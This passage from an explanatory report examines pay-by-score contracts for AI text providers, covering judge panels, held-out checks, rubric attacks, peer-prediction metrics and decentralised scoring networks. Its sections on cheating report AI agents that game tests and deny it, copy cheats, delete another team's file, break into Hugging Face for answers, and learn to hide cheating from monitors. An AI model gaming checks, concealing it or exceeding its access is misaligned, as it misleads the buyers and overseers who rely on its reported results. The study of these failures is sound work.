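The panel agreed with the experts about as well as experts tend to agree with one another. But it did no better than GPT-OSS-120B, the judge whose mistakes it was supposed to catch, and requiring all three members to agree made no visible difference. Some of the 15–28% of credits it rejected in the strong judge's runs may therefore be the panel's errors. Mahmoud and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because rejection had to be unanimous, but they are lower bounds only if the three models seldom make the same mistake.

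The expert check also puts GPT-4o-mini only four to six points behind GPT-OSS-120B, so a buyer relying on it might have chosen the cheaper judge. Under training, the gap was much wider, with 65% of new medical credits rejected for one judge and about a fifth for the other. The check could not show how easily training can exploit a judge, because the experts had marked answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not been trained to score well with these judges. It measured only how closely each judge matched the experts on those answers.

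A panel can still settle some questions. If a model's score rises much more with one judge than with three models from other companies using the same rubric, the extra gain almost certainly comes from that judge's errors. The comparison between the weak and strong judges is also fairly safe, since a bias in the panel would distort it only by favoring one of them. However, each setting had only one training run, so small differences could be luck.

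It is harder to tell whether the answers got better, because the same three models gave opposite verdicts depending on their instructions. The instructions without a rubric were not neutral either, since they scored factual correctness by the number of errors: 5 out of 7 for one or two, 3 for three or four, and 1 for five or more. An answer that is nearly three times as long will lose marks on that scale even if each statement in it is as reliable as before. Meeting more of the "include this" criteria was associated with more false claims, but not with a higher proportion of them.

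A doctor might agree with either verdict. More errors in total give a busy reader more chances to act on one, but the long answer may help a patient who would otherwise have missed a crucial fact. Only a held-out check of the trained model's answers by people who use the text could decide between the verdicts.

Checking with a second judge can even make a model that games the first look better than one that doesn't. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares pairs of answers, the CHERRL model that had learned to praise itself on VerInstruct scored 10.5, while the one trained with the clean judge scored 8.5. On IFBench, the self-praising model scored almost ten points lower than the other. Wang and colleagues suspect that its habits also raised its score with Arena-Hard's judge.

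### Cheating that no provider asked for

Some models learn to game tests during training. According to NIST, the American standards agency, reinforcement learning can lead a model to unintended solutions that earn a high reward unless the developer designs the training tasks carefully. A provider that serves such a model under a pay-by-score contract may be paid for cheating it didn't want and doesn't know about.

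*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, described systems that exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores. The same systems disavowed such strategies when asked about them, so they evidently had not misunderstood what users wanted. The problem was still widespread a year later. The British government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on scored cybersecurity tasks, and Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

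*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) covers 22 models attempting 23 hacking exercises. An audit of each run separated real solutions from passes that a model got by looking up the answer online or reading it from the test's own files. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the exercise only 26.1% of the time. At 10 cents a pass, a buyer would have paid nearly 16 cents for each real solution. Some models' pass rates were as much as five times their true solve rates, so a contract that pays per pass could easily pay more for a model that solves fewer exercises.

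Telling the models not to cheat lowered the cheating rate, from 33.0% to 8.5% under the sternest warning. However, eight models still got passes by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning than before it.

The terms of a contract might themselves encourage cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments in which agents running on six leading models learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. A payment rule based on tests is much the same. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Rejecting the cheat didn't reliably stop it from spreading, as 34% of agents cheated after seeing one that an AI reviewer had rejected. If a provider has many agents share their work, a single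 trick could therefore spread through most of a month's output.

Measuring any such rate requires detecting the cheating. Efroni (2026) argues in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and LLM judges can both be unreliable at this. The benchmark instead uses programming tasks with planted loopholes, so that software can detect when a model uses one.

The newest comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which a security company launched in December 2026. It reports how often 20 models cheated while acting as agents in 25 scenarios. The company's own pages and Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, give these rates, among others:

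| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences at the top may be due to chance. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

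The measure covers agents that overstep their authority as well as those that game a score by tampering with the scorer. One agent, for example, freed disk space by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. A model that only writes summaries has fewer opportunities for such behavior, so its rate under the hospital's contract could be quite different.

Newer models from the same company often cheat much less than older ones, as with the two Claude Opus models. Under a pay-by-score contract, though, the provider picks the model. A reseller could in good faith prefer an older, cheaper model because it passes more of the buyer's tests, without finding out how it passes them.

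## Making a payment metric harder to game

If a cheap model tuned to the buyer's test passes it as often as the target model does, no payment based on that test alone will lead the provider to supply the target model. The buyer needs more information, a score that is harder to raise, or a contract that gives the provider less reason to raise it.

### Paying only if a held-out check passes

Suppose the buyer of code pays only for answers that pass both the test and a held-out check, such as new tests the buyer writes after the provider submits the code. Suppose also that the check rejects 60% of the answers that passed the test by gaming it and 5% of the other answers that passed. The last column shows the price at which the target becomes as profitable as each rival.

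| | Cost (cents) | Passes the test | Passes both | Price needed (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 4 | 80% | 76% | – |
| Ordinary cheap model | 1 | 50% | 47.5% | 3 / 0.285 = 10.5 |
| Tuned cheap model | 1.5 | 80% | 32% | 2.5 / 0.44 = 5.7 |

The buyer has to pay a slightly higher price, 10.5 cents, whereas no price worked before. The average pay is still 8 cents an answer, because the target earns that price slightly less often. The buyer's only extra expense is running the check.

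This calculation assumes that every pass by the tuned model is gamed. If the ordinary cheap model would have passed on 50 of those 80 answers, the check rejects only 5% of those 50 and 60% of the other 30, so the tuned model passes both tests 59.5% of the time. The price rises to 2.5 / 0.165 = 15.2 cents, or 11.5 cents an answer on average.

In the simpler version, the buyer could check passing answers picked at random after submission and pay for the rest automatically. Checking 55% of passing answers is enough at a price of 10.3 cents. If the buyer checks only 10%, the price rises to 57 cents.

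The check becomes less useful as the provider learns to pass it, and each rejection helps the provider learn. The price stays at 10.5 cents until the check catches only about 35% of gamed passes. It rises to 20.8 cents when the check catches 20%, and to 62.5 cents at 10%. At 5%, the check rejects gamed and honest answers equally often, and again no price works.

A buyer can detect this decline by keeping some tasks whose results never affect pay. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) recommends this for long-running AI assistants, along with auditing randomly chosen results.

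### Adding more checks

Su also argues that gaming falls geometrically as the buyer adds checks. If K independent checks each catch a share s of false claims, a false claim passes all of them with probability (1 − s)^K. If s is 60%, that probability is 40% with one check, 16% with two and 6.4% with three.

The theorem gives this number as an upper limit on the gaming rate, which Su defines as the share of claimed successes that are false. But the proof establishes only how often a false claim gets through, and the share of paid answers that are false also depends on how many false claims the provider submits. If 80 of 100 submitted answers are gamed, a single check lets through 32 of them and all 20 sound ones, so 62% of the paid answers are gamed. With three checks the figure is about 20%, three times the supposed limit. If the provider games every answer, all the paid answers are gamed,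 however many checks there are.

More checks therefore help mainly by making gaming unprofitable, and Su's theorem assumes that any detected false claim is unprofitable. It also assumes that detection rates are fixed, which rules out a provider learning to avoid the checks.

In Su's simulation, paying a bonus for claimed success without checking the claims left the true success rate at about 54% and cost the buyer more than the work was worth. A contract with checks cut the gaming rate from 33.3% to 14.8%, and the full design, which also adjusts the agent's resources and permissions, cut it to 11.5%. The agent's response to checking is built into the model as an equation, so these results illustrate the theory but do not test it.

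### When judges share the same errors

The geometric fall also requires the checks to fail independently, and LLM judges don't. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair.

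Kohli converts this overlap into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors, the panel is equivalent to 9 / 4.13 = 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with similar correlations could not raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member on 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the panel scored 77.7% and its best member 84.2%. More complex ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

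Some of these "errors" may be defensible, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. But a buyer can't fix the misses that all judges share by adding more judges. If 5% of gamed answers fool every judge, at least 5% will get through.

Better judges may not help either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of automated judge, so passing difficult cases from one to the other helped little. Checking whether judges agree can't expose such shared errors, and *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that looking for contradictions between answers also fails when the models are consistently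 wrong in the same way.

Judges can also be much less accurate on text designed to deceive them. In *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026), the most accurate judge of ordinary financial promotions fell from 74% accuracy on those to 27% on gamed ones under one of two regulatory standards.

A buyer is better off combining different kinds of evidence than adding another judge. Running generated code, searching the original medical note for each drug mentioned, and asking a physician can all fail, but they probably won't fail on the same answers. The buyer can test this by running its checks on a batch of deliberately bad answers and counting how many pass every check.

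### Keeping the weights uncertain

Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they didn't know which part the examination would cover. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (2018), Ederer, Holden and Meyer work out when the benefits of this kind of secrecy outweigh its drawbacks.

In their model, a worker divides effort between two tasks and is the only one who knows which is easier. The employer wants both done, but can't get every type of worker to do some of each with fixed, published bonus rates. It can instead publish two payment schedules, each favoring a different task, and commit to picking one at random. The worker learns which one applies only after doing the work.

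Suppose a provider has ten units of effort to divide between accuracy and completeness, and doesn't know which of two equally likely payment schedules will apply. One pays 8 cents per unit of effort put into accuracy and 2 cents per unit put into completeness, and the other does the reverse. Putting everything into accuracy earns either 80 cents or 20 cents, an average of 50 cents, while an even split earns 50 cents under either schedule. A provider that dislikes risk will split its effort evenly, but one that cares only about the average will do whatever is easier.

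A large provider faces little risk if the buyer draws a new schedule for every answer, because the draws average out over 100,000 answers. To make the risk significant, the buyer would have to use a single draw for the whole month's work. The provider's monthly income could then vary by a factor of four, so it would want a higher average payment in return.

Ederer and colleagues prove that a transparent contract can always get the same total effort with less risk. Uncertainty therefore helps the employer only when the employer cares enough about balanced effort across the tasks, the worker knows something the employer doesn't, and the worker is risk-averse enough. It helps especially when the worker only slightly prefers one task to the other.

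A provider can't price a contract whose terms are hidden. If the hospital kept its rubric secret, the reseller couldn't work out whether Sol would earn more than Luna, and it might refuse the work or use Luna to be safe. The two-schedule contract largely avoids this problem because the provider knows both schedules and the odds, and only the draw is secret. The buyer could similarly publish a large pool of criteria and hide which ones it will apply this month.

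The provider still has to trust the buyer not to choose the cheaper schedule after seeing the work. The buyer could address this by recording its choice with a third party in advance. It also has to draw again regularly, because payments reveal which criteria are in use. Keeping the judge secret may protect the buyer less, since the translation contest suggested that training on a similar evaluator can be enough to game a hidden one.

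### Leaving out criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea in training. It leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't earn a reward every time. It scores all the answers to a prompt with the same shortened rubric to keep the comparison between them fair.

They trained Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 also marked answers to questions from separate benchmarks. These are its average scores for the largest model late in training, between steps 400 and 600:

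| Share of criteria left out | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |

Leaving out some of the rubric's criteria needs no extra calls to the judge, but it only slows the decline in the stronger judge's score. In science, that score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria left out, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. The peak scores were similar, so a developer who could tell when to stop training would gain little from the method. In medicine, leaving out 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than using the full rubric. Each setting had only one run.

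Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect. If three criteria ask for the same thing and training drops each independently with 50% probability, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to 50% and gave better results in both fields and at every model size.

Randomly omitting criteria works less well as a payment rule than these results suggest. If the criteria have equal weight and the buyer always applies the same number of them, the expected score on a random selection equals the score on the full rubric. A provider that knows the full rubric and is paid for 100,000 answers therefore has the same incentive as it would if the buyer applied every criterion. In training, the benefit seems to come from the noise, which makes it harder for the model to learn tricks aimed at a single criterion. A provider can avoid that noise by training its model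 on the full rubric.

### Attacking and repairing the rubric

The buyer can instead correct weaknesses in the criteria before the provider sees them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. For example, if a rubric only requires naming the capital of France, an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia would get full marks. If a separate judge confirms the fault, another model revises the rubric to catch it. This cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

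The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time across nine test sets, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Models trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. Accuracy was only 72.8% when the method generated answers that were not designed to exploit the rubric, so using answers that were designed to exploit it accounts for much of the gain.

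This repair takes several model calls per rubric, a trivial amount for a hospital that uses one rubric for every note. However, the same underlying model wrote both the attacks and the repairs, so the repairs may miss the same weaknesses as the attacks. Picking the better of two existing answers is also an easier test for a rubric than scoring answers from a provider who is trying to game it.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder case, questions that the supplied evidence couldn't answer. Models wrote a rubric for each question, and an attacker tried to game it. One question asked for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the evidence included no prevention trials. One criterion in the model's rubric gave full credit for answering "0.0%", which treats a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect. The false answer scored 100 and the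 honest one scored 36.

The attacker exploited the rubrics of eleven models on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, and on at least 36% of 45 especially difficult ones. Telling the models to guard against overclaiming didn't solve the problem. Rubrics based on a list of permitted and forbidden claims for each task withstood all 45 attacks, but someone has to prepare and check every list.

The exact rates are uncertain because a language model also classified which answers were dishonest. Three versions of that check, applied to the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, found successful attacks on 33%, 76% and 67% of the tasks.

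Under the hospital's rubric, when a note omits a drug's dose, a summary can earn the three points for drugs and doses by inventing one, while an accurate summary can't earn them. The hospital could fix this by giving the same credit for "dose not recorded" when the note gives no dose.

### Paying for shared information

Some scores are designed so that, in theory, rewriting or padding can't raise them. They build on peer prediction, which pays people according to how well their report helps predict someone else's independent report. Economists developed peer prediction for opinions that nobody can verify, and *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extended it to written text.

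Suppose a physician separately summarises a note and mentions the patient's penicillin allergy, which appears in 10% of the physician's summaries. The score measures how much the provider's summary raises the probability of that mention:

score = log₂(probability after reading the provider's summary / probability before)

| The provider's summary includes | Probability after reading it | Score |
|---|---|---|
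| "Allergies: reviewed" | 10% | 0 |
| "Allergic to penicillin" | 80% | 3 |
| "Allergic to penicillin", plus praise of the summary | 80% | 3 |
| "No known allergies" | 2% | −2.3 |

The average of this score over many notes is called mutual information, which measures how much knowing one text helps predict another. In practice, a language model calculates the probability of the whole reference text with and without the provider's text in its prompt.

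Rewriting a summary without going back to the note can't add information about what the physician wrote (the data-processing inequality), so it can't raise the true score. It can still raise the estimated score. If the estimate may be off by ε in either direction, the original could score ε too low and the rewritten version ε too high, for a gain of up to 2ε. This limit is useful only if the estimate stays accurate on text written to inflate the score.

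*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) introduces such a metric, called GEM, and tests it on human reviews of 300 machine-learning papers, using other reviewers' reports on the same papers as references. A variant, GEM-S, counts only information that isn't in the reviewed paper's abstract. The table shows how much each change to a review moved its score, in standard deviations.

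| Change to the review | GPT-4o as judge | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o rephrased it | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 rephrased it | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Meaningless sentences added | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Every other sentence deleted | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Replaced by a review based only on the abstract | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |

The last row is the most relevant to model substitution. The ordinary judge gave a higher score to a review by a model that had seen only the abstract, while both versions of GEM gave it a lower one. But the ordinary judge was a little more accurate on unmanipulated text. Its scores correlated at 0.54 with an instructor's grades for about 180 student reviews, compared with 0.43 for GEM and 0.48 for GEM-S.

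*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later found the same trade-off across reviews, summaries and answers to questions. The most robust metric in its tests breaks the reference into statements and uses a model to check whether the provider's text supports each one. It then subtracts the text's support for statements about an unrelated case. A line such as "Allergies: reviewed" earns nothing because it supports one patient's summary as much as another's.

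These tests used generic rewriting, not a provider training its model against the metric for months. GEM has GPT-4o rewrite every text in a standard style before scoring it, so its resistance to gaming depends partly on that step.

The method's main requirement is independent references. Xu's group warns that if every reference came from GPT-4o, GPT-4o might unfairly get the highest score. Two resellers that both used Luna could likewise earn well when they make the same mistakes. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to training and evaluating models without a stronger judge, but its theorems cover a single deceptive participant, not several that collude. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) studies a similar metric, based on judging whether two texts have the same source, and warns that it measures information shared with peers, not correctness.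 A summary would therefore earn nothing for being the only one to mention a dangerous drug interaction.

Buying reference summaries from Sol for every note would cost the hospital another $1,300 a month, so it would probably buy them for only a sample of notes. It would also have to convert the scores into payments that are never negative, because the logarithm can be negative and the hospital can't charge the provider under the contract.

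### When a flatter payment is better

If none of these defences works well enough, the buyer can reduce how much pay depends on the score. In the coding example without a held-out check, tuning costs half a cent an answer and raises the cheap model's pass rate by 30 percentage points, so it pays once a pass earns more than 0.5 / 0.3 = 1.7 cents. Making the target worthwhile takes 10 cents, so any payment large enough to encourage quality also encourages gaming. If tuning cost 5 cents an answer, it would pay only above 16.7 cents, and the original contract would work.

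A flat payment of one cent per answer buys only the ordinary cheap model. With the held-out check, the target costs 8 cents per answer plus the cost of checking. The check is worthwhile only if the target's code is worth more than the cheap model's by at least 7 cents per answer plus the cost of checking. If the difference is smaller, or no reliable check exists, the flat payment is better.

### Penalties and hidden gaming

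Penalising detected gaming can make gaming harder to see. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) models an AI system that can cheat openly or pay a little more to conceal its cheating. Suppose a pass earns 10 cents, cheating costs 0.5 cents and concealing it costs another cent. Suppose also that a monitor catches 80% of open cheating and 20% of concealed cheating.

| Profit per answer (cents) | No penalty | Payment withheld if caught | Payment withheld and a 10-cent fine |
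|---|---|---|---|
| Open cheating | 9.5 | 1.5 | −6.5 |
| Concealed cheating | 8.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

Without a penalty, a provider that cheats gains nothing by paying to conceal it. If the buyer withholds payment, concealed cheating earns 5 cents more than open cheating, and the fine widens the gap to 11 cents. To make concealed cheating unprofitable, a fine would have to exceed 32.5 cents, or about 43 cents if the monitor also wrongly flagged 5% of honest answers. Under limited liability, no fine is possible.

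A penalty can still work on tasks the system is confident of solving, because honest work earns a higher reward there than concealed cheating. It may fail on tasks that seem impossible. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and looked there for solutions and details of the scoring. According to Hochberg, the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board.

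The model's prediction also has some experimental support. Hochberg cites a study in which researchers penalised a model whenever a second model detected it cheating. After prolonged training, the first model still cheated but no longer revealed its intention to. OpenAI says it leaves training rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag an answer because of this risk.

To find out whether a penalty has stopped the gaming or only hidden it, a buyer can compare the check that affects pay with one that doesn't. If only the check that affects pay finds fewer problems each month, the provider has probably learned to evade it.

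Hochberg's model suggests two alternatives to penalties alone. The buyer can fix a flaw in the metric so that exploiting it earns nothing even if undetected, but this works only for flaws the buyer knows about. The buyer can also pay for honest reports that a task can't be done. In the example, a report has to earn the provider more than 6.5 cents to be more profitable than concealed cheating. The buyer must then check some reports, or the provider will give up on difficult tasks it could have solved. A summary that says "dose not recorded" is easy to check against the original note.

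## Networks that pay text generators by evaluator scores

In the schemes described so far, the buyer runs the evaluator or at least chooses it. Some blockchain projects offer text from networks where nobody has that role. Anyone can join, often anonymously, and run a model on their own hardware. Other participants score the answers, and the scores determine how much digital currency each operator earns. The scorers are also paid, so they too have reasons to cut costs or cheat.

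Zhang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Proof of Quality*, considered it impractical for each operator to attach a cryptographic proof that a particular model wrote the text. One kind of proof worked only for simple models with a few layers, and another took hours to check a small language model. Scoring an answer is much quicker. They used cross-encoders, small models that read a question and an answer together and return one number. The largest one they timed scored 1,666 pairs a second on a data-centre graphics processor and 48 on an ordinary processor. They also argued that users care about the quality of the answer and not how the operator computed it.

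### A round of Proof of Quality

Each request goes through the same steps:

1. The network assigns the request to a provider, who runs a model and returns an answer.
2. The network picks a few evaluators, typically three.
3. Each evaluator scores the answer from 0 to 10. In Zhang's version, evaluators first publish their scores in encrypted form and release the keys only once enough scores are in, so nobody can copy.
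4. The network averages the scores into a consensus.
5. The provider's reward depends on the consensus, and each evaluator's reward depends on how close its own score came to it.

Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Evaluation of Cost-Aware PoQ for Decentralized LLM Inference*, use a simple formula for the provider:

reward = α × quality − β × cost

Quality is the consensus divided by 10. Cost is based on response time and runs from 0 for the fastest model in the network to 1 for the slowest. The network chooses α and β. An evaluator's reward has the same form, with agreement in place of quality:

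agreement = 1 − (distance from the consensus) / 10

Suppose three evaluators give a medical summary 8, 7 and 3. The consensus is 6, so quality is 0.6. If the provider's cost is 0.2, α is 1 and β is 0.5, the provider earns 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The evaluators' agreement scores are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. If the third evaluator gave a 3 because it alone detected that the summary contains an invented drug dose, it earns the least, unless the others' costs are higher.

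Deducting cost makes sense if users value speed, but it also encourages model substitution, because it gives providers, who already bear their own running costs, a second reason to prefer a small, fast model. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) simulates a reward that adds a bonus for efficiency and a penalty for low quality. Llama-3.2-3B earned an average of 0.682 per answer and the smaller TinyLlama 0.630, although their quality scores were 0.541 and 0.205 on a scale from 0 to 1. *PoQ-Judge* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that TinyLlama takes 1.8 seconds per answer and Llama 2.0. A provider with a constant queue of requests would therefore earn about 4% more per hour by running the much worse model.

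Zhang's original formula has no cost term. The provider receives a share of the full reward equal to exp(−α × (10 − consensus)). The paper states that a large enough α always makes the better model more profitable, but a very large α shrinks both models' rewards to almost nothing. In the paper's test, GPT-4's answers averaged 7.89 and Mixtral 8x7B's 7.59. At those scores, the gap between their rewards is 2.4% of the full reward when α is 0.1, peaks at 4.9% when α is about 0.44, and falls to 3.1% when α is 1. Even at the peak, the full reward would have to be about twenty times the difference in running costs for GPT-4 to be more profitable.

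### How well cheap evaluators track quality

Tian's group at the company DGrid AI had five small open models answer 200 reading-comprehension questions and summarise 200 news articles. They measured quality by how many words each answer shared with a human-written reference. The evaluators in the 2026 study of robust scoring also compared each answer with that reference. The table shows correlations with quality.

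| Source of the score | All answers | Questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five evaluators | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Worst of five evaluators | −0.49 | −0.64 | 0.07 |
| Average of all five | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Median of all five | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 |

Taking the median removes most of the harmful effect of the worst evaluator, which tended to give better answers lower scores. But a live network has no reference answers, so for PoQ-Judge the group trained evaluators that read only the request and the answer. On a separate test set, the best one's scores had a correlation with quality of 0.83 on questions and 0.20 on summaries. The test measured summary quality by word overlap, which is a poor measure, so the 0.20 may understate how good the evaluator is. Even so, a hospital buying summaries has little reason to trust the scores.

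Evaluators are paid for agreeing with each other, but higher agreement can accompany lower quality. *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement among evaluators had a correlation of −0.55 with quality on questions and 0.19 on summaries. An evaluator that gives good answers low scores could cause the negative correlation, because it would disagree with the others most on those answers.

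An evaluator can also earn well without being useful. In the 2025 simulation, the best evaluator had a correlation of 0.66 with quality and earned 0.856 per answer, while another had a correlation of −0.24 and earned 0.834. The second evaluator was cheap to run, and its scores stayed near the average. Tian and colleagues take its earnings as a sign that the scheme rewards diversity among evaluators, but nothing in the formula does.

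Evaluators may not even need to read the answers. In Zhang's test, the cross-encoder's scores for all five models clustered around 7.8, usually within a point. The agreement formula deducts a tenth of the agreement payment for a score that is one point off, so an evaluator that submitted 7.8 every time would usually keep at least 90% of it. Encrypting the scores does not prevent this. Zhang's own formula can penalise distance more steeply. The paper argues that a guesser would then earn little, but it assumes that every other evaluator is honest.

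### Evaluators who lie

A provider can run evaluators of its own, or bribe some, and so in effect grade its own work, as some commercial vendors do. Suppose three evaluators would honestly give an answer 5, and the dishonest ones add 3 points. With α at 1 and costs ignored, the provider's gain and the dishonest evaluators' combined loss of agreement pay are:

| Dishonest evaluators | Average: gain | Average: loss | Median: gain | Median: loss |
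|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Two of three | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 |
| All three | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

The median protects better against a single liar, but two liars who agree determine it. The honest evaluator then looks like the outlier and loses 0.30.

The simulations show the same thing. Tian and colleagues replayed 5,000 rounds for each setting, using stored answers and scores, and altered the scores from some of the five evaluators. No real participants earned or lost money, and the simulated dishonest evaluators never changed their strategy. The table shows how the provider's average reward changed when four of the five evaluators were dishonest.

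| Attack | Average | Median | Trust weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | −1.1% | −0.5% | −1.1% |
| Occasional large errors | −2.2% | −0.8% | −2.2% |
| Lowering every score | −52.1% | −57.2% | −52.2% |
| Raising every score | +39.3% | +44.9% | +39.4% |

Four liars among five evaluators is an extreme case, in which any three evaluators include at least two liars and no median could help. With two liars among the five, a random three would include both 30% of the time. The small changes in the first two rows are not very reassuring either, because errors in both directions cancel out in the average reward even if individual answers earn far too much or too little.

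The trust weights were meant to reduce the influence of unreliable evaluators, but they did not undo any of the attack's effect. An evaluator gained trust whenever its score was within 5 points of the consensus on a 10-point scale. Without any attack, evaluators were on average only 0.9 to 2.1 points from the consensus, so nearly every evaluator's weight could rise to the maximum. A dishonest evaluator that added 3 points to every score would usually gain trust too. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the weights can saturate and suggest adding occasional tasks with better supervision.

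In 2024, a public security contest found similar weaknesses in the software of Dria, a network that pays validators to score answers from language models. The software discarded scores more than one standard deviation from the mean and paid the validators whose scores remained. CodeHawks (2024), the contest's host, published a finding that validators could collect this fee without doing honest work. *Validator Score Manipulation Enables Response Selection Control* (CodeHawks, 2024) showed that one extremely high score could influence which answer won. For example, if three validators give a 3 and a fourth gives an 8, the software discards the 8 and the final score is 3. If a fifth could submit 100, the standard deviation would grow so much that the software would discard only the 100, raising the final score to 4.25.

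### Bittensor

Bittensor is a much larger network that already pays real money. It consists of subnets, separate markets for tasks such as writing text or generating images. In each one, miners do the work and validators score it. Maymin (2026), in *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*, counted 128 subnets in March 2026, which together received about $1.2 million a day in newly created currency. Maymin co-owns a project on the network.

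Within a subnet, 41% of this currency traditionally goes to miners, 41% to validators and the people who back them, and 18% to the subnet's owner. According to Bittensor's *Emissions*, this split is now only the default, and owners can change it as long as miners get at least 33% and validators at most 50%.

Miners on a subnet divide a fixed pot, so their scores determine only each miner's share. If they all switched to a cheaper model and their relative scores stayed the same, each would earn as much as before. The subnet's total payout depends mainly on the market price of its token, which might eventually fall if the work got worse.

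Validators back their scores with stake, currency that they or their supporters have locked up. For each miner, the network finds the highest score that validators with about half the stake support, and cuts any higher score down to that level. Bittensor's documentation gives this example:

| | Stake | Miner 1 | Miner 2 | Miner 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator A | 40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Validator B | 35 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
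| Validator C | 25 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Highest score allowed | | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Share of the miners' pot | | 26.1% | 41.0% | 32.8% |

Validator A has the most stake and strongly favors miner 1, giving it a score of 0.60, but the network cuts that score to 0.20. Without such cuts, miner 1 would get 33.5% of the reward pool. This protection fails if one group holds more than half the stake, because that group then sets the consensus alone.

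Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, examined 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025 and found that the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake in the median subnet. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake.

They also concluded that rewards correlate much more strongly with stake than with performance. Across subnets, the correlation between stake and reward was typically 0.80 to 0.95 for validators and 0.50 to 0.80 for miners. The correlation between performance and reward was about 0.50 for validators and 0.10 to 0.30 for miners.

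These figures are weaker evidence about quality than they seem. Lui and Sun measured a miner's performance by its "trust", the share of its score that remained after the cuts, so a miner that every validator agrees is terrible has perfect trust. Validators earn in proportion to their stake by design, so the first correlation is expected. For miners, higher earnings may lead to higher stake rather than the reverse, since Maymin notes that they often stake what they earn. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, which has its own decentralised AI platform. Their data end just before Bittensor changed how it divides currency among subnets. The study gives good reason to worry about who controls the scores, but it can't establish whether better text earned more.

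### Copying the consensus

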